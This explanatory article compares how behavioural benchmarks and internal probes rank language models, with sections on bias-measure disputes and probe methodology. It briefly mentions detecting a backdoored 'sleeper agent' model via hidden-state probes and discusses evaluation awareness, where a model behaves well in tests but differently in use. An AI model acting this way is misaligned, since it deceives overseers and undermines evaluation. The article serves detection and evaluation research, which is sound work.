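# Agreement between behavioural benchmarks and internal probes in ranking AI models

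## Two ways to score a model

A behavioural benchmark gives a model tasks and scores its answers. A probe is a small classifier that an evaluator trains on the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and its score is how well it recovers some property of the input from those numbers. Each method gives every model one score, so each can be used to rank the same set of models. Agreement between benchmarks and probes is the degree to which the two rankings match.

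### Scoring the answers

The models here are language models, which are programs that predict text. Chang and Bergen (2024) describe how they work in *Language Model Behavior*. The model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 250,000. It then computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the input and repeats the process. The text is the same every time if the software always picks the most probable token, but varies between runs if it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

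A behavioural benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's responses, most often by the share that are correct. A leaderboard is a table of models ranked by that score.

There are two common scoring rules. Under one, the model writes an answer and the evaluator checks the text. The other works for multiple-choice questions and needs no writing at all: the evaluator attaches each option to the question in turn and looks up how probable the model finds it. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write the score of option $a_i$ after question $x$ as

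$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j}),$$

where $a_i^j$ is the option's $j$-th token and $a_i^{<j}$ stands for the tokens before it. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the sum, so long options start at a disadvantage, and evaluators often divide by the option's length to compensate.

These rules can give different results for the same question. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 and "Sydney" 0.25. The probability rule marks it right. But if the same model writes out its answer, it may start with "The" and end the sentence with Sydney.

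The choice of rule sometimes depends on whether the evaluator can access a model's probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, applies the probability rule to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and scores generated text for closed models, because their probabilities are not accessible. Compute also affects the choice. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) counts one pass through the model per option under the probability rule and one pass per token for a written answer, and written answers have many more tokens than questions have options.

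The choice of scoring method can change how models rank. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 models of several sizes whether a conclusion followed from some premises. When the software allowed only YES or NO, accuracy rose with size, from 50.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 92.3% at 4 billion and 94.3% at 8 billion. When the models wrote freely, the 8-billion model dropped to 84.8%, below the 4-billion model's 93.2%. The 8-billion model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free responses.

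Qian and colleagues compared two scoring setups on six 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in their Norwegian training text. One setup scored the full text of each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The other listed the alternatives and scored their letters, and it also normalised and averaged the results differently. The two setups ranked the models in largely opposite orders, and the model at the top of one ranking was at the bottom of the other. So even before any comparison with a probe, the same models can have several behavioural rankings, depending on how the evaluator scores them.

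### Reading the hidden states

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100 of them by Chang and Bergen's count. Each layer brings in information from other tokens, transforms the result and adds it to the list. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. The model computes its output probabilities from the hidden states after the last layer.

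A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state reveals some property of the text. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, the probe predicts

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are what the evaluator fits, and $g$ turns the sum into a label or a probability. The model itself does not change.

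Here is an invented example small enough to work out by hand. The property is whether a sentence is in the past or present tense, and each hidden state has only two numbers, $a$ and $b$ (real ones have hundreds or thousands).

| Purpose | Sentence | Tense | Hidden state $(a, b)$ | $2a - b$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting | The dog barked | past | (3, 1) | 5 |
| Fitting | She closed the door | past | (4, 2) | 6 |
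| Fitting | The dog barks | present | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Fitting | She closes the door | present | (2, 3) | 1 |
| Testing | They painted the fence | past | (4, 1) | 7 |
| Testing | He lost his keys | past | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Testing | They paint the fence | present | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Testing | He loses his keys | present | (2, 4) | 0 |

The average hidden state of the two past-tense fitting sentences is (3.5, 1.5), and that of the two present-tense ones is (1.5, 2.5). Subtracting the second from the first gives the probe's direction, (2, −1). The last column shows how far each sentence lies along this direction. The past-tense fitting sentences average 5.5 and the present-tense ones average 0.5, so a natural cutoff is the midpoint, 3, and anything above it counts as past tense. The probe gets three of the four new sentences right. It misses "He lost his keys", which scores 2.

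Accuracy of 75% understates how well this probe separates the tenses, though, because both past-tense test sentences score above both present-tense ones and only the cutoff is in the wrong place. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Here the past-tense sentence scores higher in all four pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

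Barez and colleagues describe taking the difference of two averages to find a direction in the hidden states of a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appeared. The direction came from pairs of short exchanges in which someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous and it replies yes or no. None of these exchanges contained the trigger. The model's hidden states, measured along that direction, separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Other researchers, including Villuri and colleagues, fit the weights by logistic regression instead.

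### What each score licenses

An evaluator usually wants to know about a construct, such as reasoning ability or honesty, rather than either score itself. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly.

A behavioural score shows what a model did with particular prompts under a particular scoring rule. It can overstate or understate the ability it is meant to measure. A model may score well because the questions were in its training data, or score badly even though it has the information it needs to answer. The smallest model in Villuri and colleagues' experiment answered YES to all 1,200 questions, half of which should have been answered NO, so its answers gave no information about which conclusions were valid. But a probe on its hidden states separated valid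 conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, on logical structures that were not used to fit the probe. The difference between the model's own scores for YES and NO reached an AUROC of 0.89. The model favoured YES more strongly when YES was right, but it favoured YES enough on every question to give that answer. Shifting the cutoff between YES and NO, with no other change, raised its accuracy to 81%.

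A high probe score shows that information can be recovered from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to the method, in which evaluators fit the probe separately from the model and leave the model's own task out of the analysis. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed, using small networks and synthetic data, that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise irrelevant to the networks' task. A low probe score is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

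Showing use takes an intervention. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, the experimenter removes the part of each hidden state that lies along the probe's direction $w$,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and checks whether the model's output changes. In the tense example, $w$ is (2, −1) and "The dog barked" has the hidden state (3, 1). The formula turns it into (1, 2), which happens to be exactly the hidden state of "The dog barks". If the model now continues the story in the present tense, it was using that direction. If it carries on in the past tense, the result is unclear, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

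### Competence and performance

Linguistics has a similar contrast. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished linguistic competence, the unconscious understanding of a language, from linguistic performance, the use of it in actual utterances. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues apply these terms to language models in *Holmes*. They argue that a benchmark that asks questions in words tests performance, and mixes knowledge of grammar with the ability to follow instructions. Holmes therefore fits linear probes to the models' last-layer hidden states instead of prompting the models. It uses 208 datasets, covering topics such as parts of speech and negation, and ranks 59 models by how often each beats the others. Its ranking agrees moderately with one prompt-based leaderboard and hardly at all with another.

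The term "competence" overstates what a probe measures. Speakers use the knowledge that makes up their competence, whereas a probe can recover information that the model never uses. Waldis and colleagues' method can also score a bag-of-words representation, which is little more than a count of the words in a text and involves no understanding, even unconscious. The distinction between competence and performance still helps explain why the two kinds of score might differ, as long as probe scores are treated as evidence about competence rather than as competence itself.

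### Why compare the rankings

If probes ranked models the same way behavioural benchmarks do, evaluators could use them instead and avoid much of the work of prompt design. Probe scores do not depend on whether a model obeys an instruction to answer in one word, and they need no rule for finding an answer in a page of text. Probes would not necessarily save computing time, though. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Holmes takes about six days of GPU time to collect the hidden states and another two to run the probes.

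The other hope is that a probe could check a benchmark. Barez and colleagues list several ways benchmark scores can mislead, including leaked test questions and tests so easy that every model scores near the top. They also discuss evaluation awareness, which *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines as a trained model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated. A model with this ability could behave well in tests but differently in real use. Whether a model counts as recognising a test depends on how researchers look for it. Nayan and colleagues distinguish a behavioural level (the outputs change when a prompt looks like a test), a representational level (the hidden states differ between tests and real use) and a mechanistic level (altering particular internal features changes the behaviour).

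Both hopes rest on a principle from psychological testing, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies to AI benchmarks. The principle is that a test's results should correlate with results from tests of similar things, and not with results from tests of different things. The first condition is called convergent validity, and a probe ranking that matched a benchmark ranking would be evidence of it. The second condition matters because larger models may do better on everything. A grammar probe would then agree with a geography benchmark, and that agreement would be little evidence that the probe measures grammar.

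Probing a model requires its hidden states, which outside researchers can in practice get only by running the model from its weights, so only developers can probe their closed models. In a May 2026 table from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the highest-scoring models were available only through their developers' online services. But the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months overall as of May 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The small size of the models studied limits the comparisons more. Nayan and colleagues' 37 models run from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and Villuri and colleagues stopped at 8 billion, although developers have released open-weight models with more than 200 billion. The published comparisons therefore mostly cover small models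 and do not establish how the strongest models of 2026 would rank.

Turning scores into rankings is simple. Take four invented models with a benchmark accuracy and a probe AUROC for each:

| Model | Benchmark accuracy | Rank | Probe AUROC | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.82 | 1 | 0.91 | 2 |
| B | 0.74 | 2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| C | 0.61 | 3 | 0.78 | 4 |
| D | 0.55 | 4 | 0.88 | 3 |

The two tests agree on four of the six pairs of models, since both rank A and B above C and D. They disagree on the order of A and B and on the order of C and D. Ranks make the columns comparable even though one holds accuracies and the other AUROCs, but they hide the size of the differences. A and B swap ranks with a probe difference of 0.04, which might be noise, while C and D swap with a difference of 0.10.

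Every probe score in the table is also higher than the accuracy beside it, but this does not affect the ranks. Subtracting 0.05 from every probe score would leave the order the same. The model that always answered YES had a very large gap between its probe score and its accuracy, but a gap in one model cannot show whether two rankings agree. The rankings differ only when the gap varies enough between models to change their order.

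## Choosing the models and matching the two tests

A probe and a benchmark may rank models differently because the models' answers don't reflect everything in their hidden states. That is the interesting case. But the rankings may also differ because the two tests measured different abilities, used different questions, or covered a handful of models that happened to disagree. An evaluator can rule out much of this by making five decisions, in this order, before running anything:

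1. **State the construct.** "Reasoning" is too broad, because two tests of reasoning may have little in common. "Telling whether a conclusion follows from its premises" is narrow enough for someone else to check that both tests measure it.
2. **Use the same items for both scores where possible.** The model answers a set of questions, and the probe reads the hidden states the model computes for those same questions. The probe still needs separate examples for fitting.
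3. **Fix the prompt and the scoring rule.** A change of prompt changes the hidden states as well as the answers, so both scores should come from the same wording. The scoring rule matters because, as Qian and colleagues found, two scoring setups can nearly reverse a ranking. The evaluator also fixes the layer to probe and any control task, which is a task unrelated to the construct that shows how much of a probe score comes from something else.
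4. **Choose the models before seeing any results.** Twelve candidates give 924 different sets of six, and some of those sets will show strong agreement by luck.
5. **Record each model's family, size and training type.** A family is a group of models from one developer that share design and training data, so its members are not fully independent evidence. Training type means, for example, whether the developer only trained the model to predict text or also trained it to follow instructions.

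*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) is an example of committing to a study's design in advance. It tests whether eight language models treat people differently according to their Chilean surnames. Before the main run, Abdullah X fixed the list of models, the 1,032 prompts for each model and the analysis plan, and took digital fingerprints of them so that any later change could be detected. Some models then needed technical adjustments, which Abdullah X documented and made without looking at the main results.

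The best evidence that matching the two tests matters comes from work on social bias, where researchers have disputed since 2020 whether internal and behavioural measures agree.

### The dispute over bias measures

Bias researchers call a measure intrinsic if it comes from a model's internal representations, and extrinsic if it comes from how the model performs on a task. This distinction is close to the one between probe scores and behavioural scores, although many intrinsic measures compare distances instead of fitting a classifier.

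The dispute began with word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. The usual intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It takes two sets of target words, such as stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs, and two sets of attribute words, such as "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For each target word $t$ it computes

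$$s(t) = \operatorname{sim}(t, M) - \operatorname{sim}(t, F),$$

where $M$ and $F$ are the two attribute sets (here the male and the female words) and $\operatorname{sim}$ is the target word's average cosine similarity to the words in a set. Cosine similarity is higher when two lists of numbers point in more similar directions. WEAT adds up $s(t)$ over one set of target words and subtracts the total for the other.

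Suppose "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the male words and 0.3 to the female words, so its $s$ is 0.2. "Nurse" has average similarities of 0.2 and 0.5, so its $s$ is −0.3. With only these two target words, WEAT is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. An embedding that associated each job equally with men and women would score 0.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether reducing bias in embeddings makes the applications built on them fairer, as many researchers working on reducing it had assumed. They trained embeddings with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and made versions with more or less bias by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They measured each version's bias with WEAT, trained an application on it, and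 measured how much worse the application performed for one group than for another. One application was coreference resolution (working out whom a word like "she" refers to). The other was hate speech detection, in English and Spanish.

Across hundreds of trained models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation that held in all conditions. In coreference, the correlation was moderately positive with word2vec embeddings, but there was none with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall (the share of hate speech the detector catches) was moderately positive when they altered the embeddings after training and moderately negative when they altered the training text. They advised researchers to measure bias in applications directly.

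Their clearest positive result came where the two tests were most alike. WinoBias, the coreference test, uses sentences about people in stereotyped jobs, and some WEAT word lists also contain career words. This suggested that mismatched tests might explain at least some of the missing correlations.

*Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) isolated the effect of the dataset. Its intrinsic measure was a probe, which measures how easily a classifier can extract a person's gender from a model's hidden states. The models predicted people's occupations from short biographies and differed in how their training data was prepared: some were trained on the original biographies, some on sets balanced by gender, and some on text without words like "he" and "she". When the probe ran on the same biographies as the occupation task, its scores correlated with a behavioural measure of bias at $r^2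 = 0.567$. The Pearson correlation $r$, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was therefore about 0.75 in size.

Orgad and Belinkov then ran the same kind of probe on WinoBias sentences, with the same models and behavioural scores. The $r^2$ fell to 0.025, a correlation of about 0.16. Someone who had run only this version would have concluded that gender information in the hidden states was almost unrelated to biased behaviour.

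Changing the mix of items within one dataset can even reverse a correlation. In another experiment, Orgad and Belinkov measured the gap between men and women in one occupation classifier's precision for each profession (how often the classifier is right when it predicts that profession). They correlated these gaps with the share of women in each profession in the training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, but −0.80 and −0.89 on two versions with equal numbers of men and women in every profession. They recommend holding either the dataset or the metric fixed while varying the other.

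Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, revisited the 2020 experiment. One of its WEAT lists compares words for mathematics with words for the arts, whereas WinoBias is about jobs. An embedding could associate mathematics with men without associating doctors with men. So Katô and Miyao took new word lists from each application's own data and repeated the English experiment with 45 embeddings in each setting. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and each application's gender bias, across both embedding algorithms and several performance measures.

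| Source of the WEAT word lists | Coreference (WinoBias) | Hate speech detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard lists, as in 2020 | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| The application's own data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

For coreference, aligning the two measures turned a correlation near zero into a strong one. Another intrinsic measure is more like a probe, because it trains a small classifier on the embeddings. Its correlations with WinoBias were moderate, from 0.56 to 0.67, and also disappeared with the standard lists. Katô and Miyao note that Cao and colleagues had reported a similar effect of matching for language models in 2022.

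Some of the improvement could come from the embeddings rather than the bias measure, because Katô and Miyao changed both. They used the new lists to measure bias and expanded versions of those lists to create the more and less biased embeddings. The embeddings that gave near-zero correlations had been altered using words about careers, families, school subjects and the arts, so they may have differed less in the job stereotypes that WinoBias measures, leaving less of the relevant bias to detect.

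The correlation for hate speech was still weak when the two tests were matched. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet containing a hateful word is not always hate speech, so a detector depends on more than the associations between individual words, but they did not test this explanation. A weak correlation between matched tests is much more informative than one between mismatched tests, because matching removes an obvious reason for the disagreement.

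Even with a strong correlation between the two tests, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero showed a gap of around 0.1 on WinoBias (in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall). WEAT could therefore put the embeddings in roughly the right order and still show no bias in one that behaved in a biased way.

### What researchers have found for large language models

The word "intrinsic" has changed its meaning, so a recent comparison of intrinsic and extrinsic bias may involve no hidden states. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) trace the change in *Bias in Language Models*. The word once meant only measures computed from embeddings. Researchers then applied it to the probabilities that language models give to words, and later to any test they ran before fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task.

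In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they used different metrics for intrinsic and extrinsic bias. They used one metric for both, the difference between how often a model picks an occupation when the sentence has a male pronoun and when it has a female one. They measured intrinsic bias from token probabilities and extrinsic bias from written answers to prompts, so both scores are behavioural. On WinoBias, the two scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in each of four models.

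That correlation runs across 40 occupations within each model, so it shows that both methods find bias in the same occupations, but not that they rank the models the same way. In their table of average bias, Llama 3 8B was the most biased of the four models by token probabilities, at 36.9%, but the second least biased when the prompt included a few worked examples, at 25.7%. The two methods put the models in the same order in four of the six possible pairs. Four models are too few to establish much, but they do show that two methods can correlate almost perfectly within each model and still rank the models differently.

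Lum and colleagues compared seven models to see whether short artificial bias tests predict behaviour in more realistic tasks. The models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English, and each task was scored on three measures of gender bias. Among the three Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter one was the least biased on all three artificial tests but in only two of the nine realistic comparisons. Picking a model at random would give three on average. The rankings also differed between the realistic tasks, so there was no single behavioural ranking for a probe to match.

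Abdullah X found a similar gap in 2026 models, again between two behavioural measures. When asked to spread 100 probability points over levels of social status, seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status points to elite Chilean surnames than to common ones. The models also scored matched applications for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, where only the name differed. Across models, the strength of the association between surname and status had a Pearson correlation of 0.20 with the name's effect on decisions, and a rank correlation of 0.07. Abdullah X calls the estimate imprecise because there were only eight models. The order of five of the models may also be mostly noise, because their effects on decisions were within 0.1 standard deviations of zero.

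In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on harmful and harmless data, then blended the results to get seven versions of each model, ranging from safe to harmful. For each version, they measured how far its hidden states for sentences about a social group had moved towards those for positive or negative sentences, compared with the original model. This shift correlated with the change in biased output in 15 of 18 settings (three models, two fine-tuning methods and three benchmarks), with correlations of up to 0.84 in absolute value. Each data point is one group in one version, so points from the same version aren't independent. When the researchers resampled whole versions to allow for this, the confidence interval still excluded zero in 14 of the 18 settings.

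This is good evidence that hidden states can track changes in behaviour among close variants of one model, but weaker evidence about ranking different models, which vary in many more ways. The study also shows why an evaluator should record each model's family and size. Gemma gave the weakest results throughout, with a correlation of −0.04 in one setting. Jeliński and colleagues think the most likely reason is that their Gemma model was about half the size of the others, but it was also the only Gemma model, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of family.

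Two more papers suggest other ways the measures can diverge. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), linear bias probes reach an AUROC of 1.0 on counterfactual tests, where the same text appears with a different group named, but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text. Scores from a probe fitted and tested on tidy sentence pairs may therefore have little relation to scores on a benchmark made of ordinary documents. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studies credit decisions by instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions. The models' outputs were fair across racially associated names, but their internal representations still differed, and pushing those representations towards one group changed the decisions. If instruction tuning tends to hide bias like this, a ranking that mixes instruction-tuned and untuned models could show weak agreement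 for that reason alone. Evaluators can check for this if they record each model's training type.

None of these newer studies ranks different large language models both by a probe and by their behaviour on the same items. They support matching the two tests, but they do not establish how well the rankings would then agree.

### How the choice of models changes the answer

Two well-matched tests can still seem to agree or disagree depending on which models an evaluator includes. The most detailed evidence comes from comparisons between behavioural benchmarks. Developers often validate a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models much as an established one does. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) examined this practice using more than 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It measured agreement mainly with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs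 of models both rankings place in the same order.

They found that a benchmark's measured agreement depends on the reference, the established benchmark it is compared with. Alpaca v2, a test of following instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench. Both references test conversation, and developers treat them as measuring similar abilities, so a developer could report either number as validation.

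Agreement also depends on the range of models compared. Perlitz and colleagues compared Chatbot Arena with three other benchmarks over its top 15, top 10 and top 5 models, and agreement changed with the cutoff. In general, benchmarks agreed less over models with neighbouring ranks than over models drawn at random from the whole range. Neighbours have similar scores, so a small change can reverse their order. For example, an evaluator who tested only A and B from the four invented models in the earlier table would find complete disagreement.

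Tau is also unstable when few models are compared. With the fewest models, its standard deviation across random sets was nearly 0.25. Between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models.

The choice of statistic can change the verdict even when the data stay the same. Across pairs of benchmarks, Perlitz and colleagues found that the Pearson correlation was roughly

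$$r = 0.86\,\tau + 0.21.$$

A tau of 0.65 therefore corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.77. Researchers have often used fixed thresholds such as 0.7 or 0.8 for "high" agreement. With a threshold of 0.7, this pair of benchmarks would show high agreement by Pearson correlation but not by tau.

Perlitz and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Combine several suitable benchmarks into one reference by averaging how often each model beats the others.
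- Use at least 10 models, sampled at random from the full range of sizes, designs and training methods.
- Report agreement at several levels of detail, such as sets of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.
- Judge a correlation against those that other benchmarks achieve with the same reference, and count it as agreement if it is no more than one standard deviation below their average.

For example, if other benchmarks had an average tau of 0.70 with the reference and a standard deviation of 0.10, a new benchmark would need a tau above 0.60. Perlitz and colleagues built these steps into a software package called BenchBench. Without their recommendations, the agreement score for a pair of tests had a standard deviation of 0.31 across reasonable setups. Better model selection alone reduced this to 0.20, and all the recommendations together reduced it to 0.10.

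A probe study can adopt most of this, but a combined reference conflicts with using the same items for both scores. Averaging many benchmarks makes the behavioural ranking more stable but adds questions not used for the probe score. Given the bias results, it seems safer to use the matched items for the main comparison and report a combined reference for the same construct beside it. Random sampling also needs adjusting, since outside researchers can probe only open-weight models. They could set a rule for eligible models in advance, such as every open-weight instruction-tuned model under 10 billion parameters from a given year, and sample at random from those.

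Perlitz and colleagues point out that low agreement has at least two possible causes. The tests may measure different things, or one may be too noisy to reproduce its own ranking on new questions. High agreement is also ambiguous because it may reflect only general ability, as with the earlier grammar probe and geography benchmark.

Epoch AI computed Spearman's rho, another rank correlation, for pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a mathematics test and a coding test. If a probe for mathematical reasoning had a rho of 0.7 with a mathematics benchmark, it would therefore agree with that benchmark only about as closely as a coding benchmark might.

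0.73 is only a rough yardstick, because it depends heavily on the age range of the models. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025. Almost any test would rank the 2019 models below the 2025 ones, which raises the correlation. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves much more room for disagreement. Probe studies often use models of similar age and size, so even two good behavioural tests might correlate well below 0.73 on those models. A fairer yardstick is the agreement between the study's behavioural test and a second behavioural test of the same construct, given to the same models.

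## Making probe scores comparable between models

A ranking by probe score is useful only if the differences between the scores come from the models. Errors that favour some models over others distort the ranking, and most choices an evaluator makes when fitting a probe can cause them.

### Layer

Models differ in depth, so layer 16 may be halfway through one model and a quarter of the way through another. This matters because probes can detect a property much better at some layers than at others. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes at every layer of six instruction-tuned models to predict whether a passage was relevant to a search query. The probes generally did worst in the early layers and best in the middle-to-late ones.

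If an evaluator probes every layer and uses the test data to pick the best one, the reported score includes some luck, and deeper models have more chances to get a lucky score. Suppose all of a model's layers are equally good and each layer's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best score from 10 layers would then overstate the true score by about 0.03 on average, and the best from 100 layers by about 0.05. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states.

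The solution is to choose the layer on separate validation data. Bernardelle and colleagues split 54 queries into five groups and tested on each group in turn, using the other queries to fit the probes and choose the layer. They kept all the passages for a query together, so that no probe was tested on a query used to fit it. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human labels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The layers chosen on validation data scored between 0 and 0.037 lower than the layers that did best on the test data.

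That is small but can still change the order of the models. The table shows the scores when any passage with a human grade of at least 1 out of 3 counts as relevant.

| Model | Probe, validation-chosen layer | Probe, best test layer | Model's written answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.306 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.381 |
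| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.344 | 0.355 | 0.321 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.193 |

Choosing the layer on the test data would move Qwen2.5 above Qwen3.5, and Qwen3 above Llama.

Unlike the bias studies, the table also lets us compare a probe ranking of different language models with a behavioural ranking on the same items. The validation-chosen probes and the written answers put 8 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order, about what chance would give. But they agree on 13 pairs when only grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, and on 11 when the full four-grade scale is used. The most likely reason for the poor agreement in the table is that the probe scores there are so close together. They span only 0.048, while each model's score varied between the five test groups with a standard deviation of 0.065 to 0.105.

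Bernardelle and colleagues also used the labels from each language model to rank search systems, and compared these rankings with the one from human labels. For Llama, Aya and Gemma, the probe's labels generally gave a ranking much closer to the human one than the written labels did. Qwen2.5's written labels already worked well, so there was less room for the probe to improve on them. The written labels also sometimes did better at the very top of the ranking.

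This does not necessarily mean that Llama, Aya and Gemma held more information than their written answers showed. The probes learned from human labels, including how common each grade was, while the models answered without those labels. Aya gave the top grade in 37.0% of its readable answers, whereas people gave it to 5.7% of passages. A probe can correct this overuse of the top grade without finding any information missing from the answers, and the correction improves some models' scores more than others'.

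Averaging probe scores over all layers avoids having to choose one, but it can change how the models rank. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, predicted language learners' proficiency from their essays using seven embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. They scored the predictions with a version of kappa that penalises larger errors more heavily. At the best layer, Qwen3 8B scored higher than Qwen3 4B (0.712 against 0.705, averaged over five kinds of probe). Averaged over all layers, Qwen3 8B scored lower (0.643 against 0.661).

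### Hidden-state width

A wider hidden state gives the probe more inputs. The hidden states in Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's models range from 768 to 4,096 numbers. A linear probe with $d$ inputs can usually fit any labels on $d + 1$ examples perfectly, even random ones. A probe fitted to 3,000 examples could therefore match random labels perfectly on the widest of these models but not on the narrowest. Extra width can raise a test score by giving the probe more information, or lower it by making this overfitting easier.

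Regularisation limits overfitting by penalising large weights. The evaluator fits the probe by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label for hidden state $h_i$, $w$ is the probe's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Using the same regularisation strength $\lambda$ for every model makes the comparison unfair. Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *GENEB*, ranked 40 models of DNA sequences by probe score, and tried five strengths on 11 of them. With all the fitting data, Spearman's rho between the rankings at two different strengths averaged 0.766, and was only 0.436 for the least similar pair. LucaOne's average score ranged from 0.415 to 0.614, the highest of any of the 11 models, while GenomeOcean-500M's varied by only 0.014. The five strengths covered a 10,000-fold range, and neighbouring strengths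 gave more similar rankings. Even so, it is safer to choose the strength for each model separately, using validation data and the same list of candidates. Bernardelle and colleagues did this with 13 strengths.

Another approach is to project every model's hidden states down to the same number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the $k$ directions along which the hidden states vary most, and replaces each hidden state $h$ with

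$$z = W(h - \mu),$$

where the rows of $W$ are those directions and $\mu$ is the average hidden state. The evaluator computes both from the fitting data alone. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses $k = 64$, so the probe has 64 inputs however wide the model is.

PCA ignores the labels, so it may discard the information the probe needs in one model but keep it in another. Repeating the analysis with several values of $k$ is a useful check. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) varied $k$ from 4 to 64, and the best accuracy for each property changed by at most 5 percentage points. This is reassuring for a claim about a single model, but 5 points could be more than the gap between two models in a ranking, so the evaluator should check whether the order changes with $k$.

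*Beyond Decodability* (2026) illustrates how much dimension alone can matter. It predicts a speech model's hidden states from known features of the input, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does. Cutting the features that describe words to 25 dimensions left about 57% of their original contribution, and cutting them to 10 left about 29%.

### Probe type

A linear probe might underrate models that store a property in a form a weighted sum misses. Ledneva and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear probe and a non-linear probe (a small neural network) for 11 models on 13 tasks. Across the 143 model-task pairs, the two sets of scores had a rho of 0.964.

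That number makes the agreement look stronger than it is for any one task. Some tasks are easier than others under both probes, which raises the correlation even if the models' order changes within each task. The correlations within tasks matter more to an evaluator interested in a single construct. Their median was 0.855, but they ranged from 0.982 down to 0.391 for one promoter task and −0.082 for a task on regulatory DNA. The last value is so close to zero that the two orders were unrelated rather than reversed. Ledneva and colleagues explain that the models' scores on that task were very close together, so noise determined their order.

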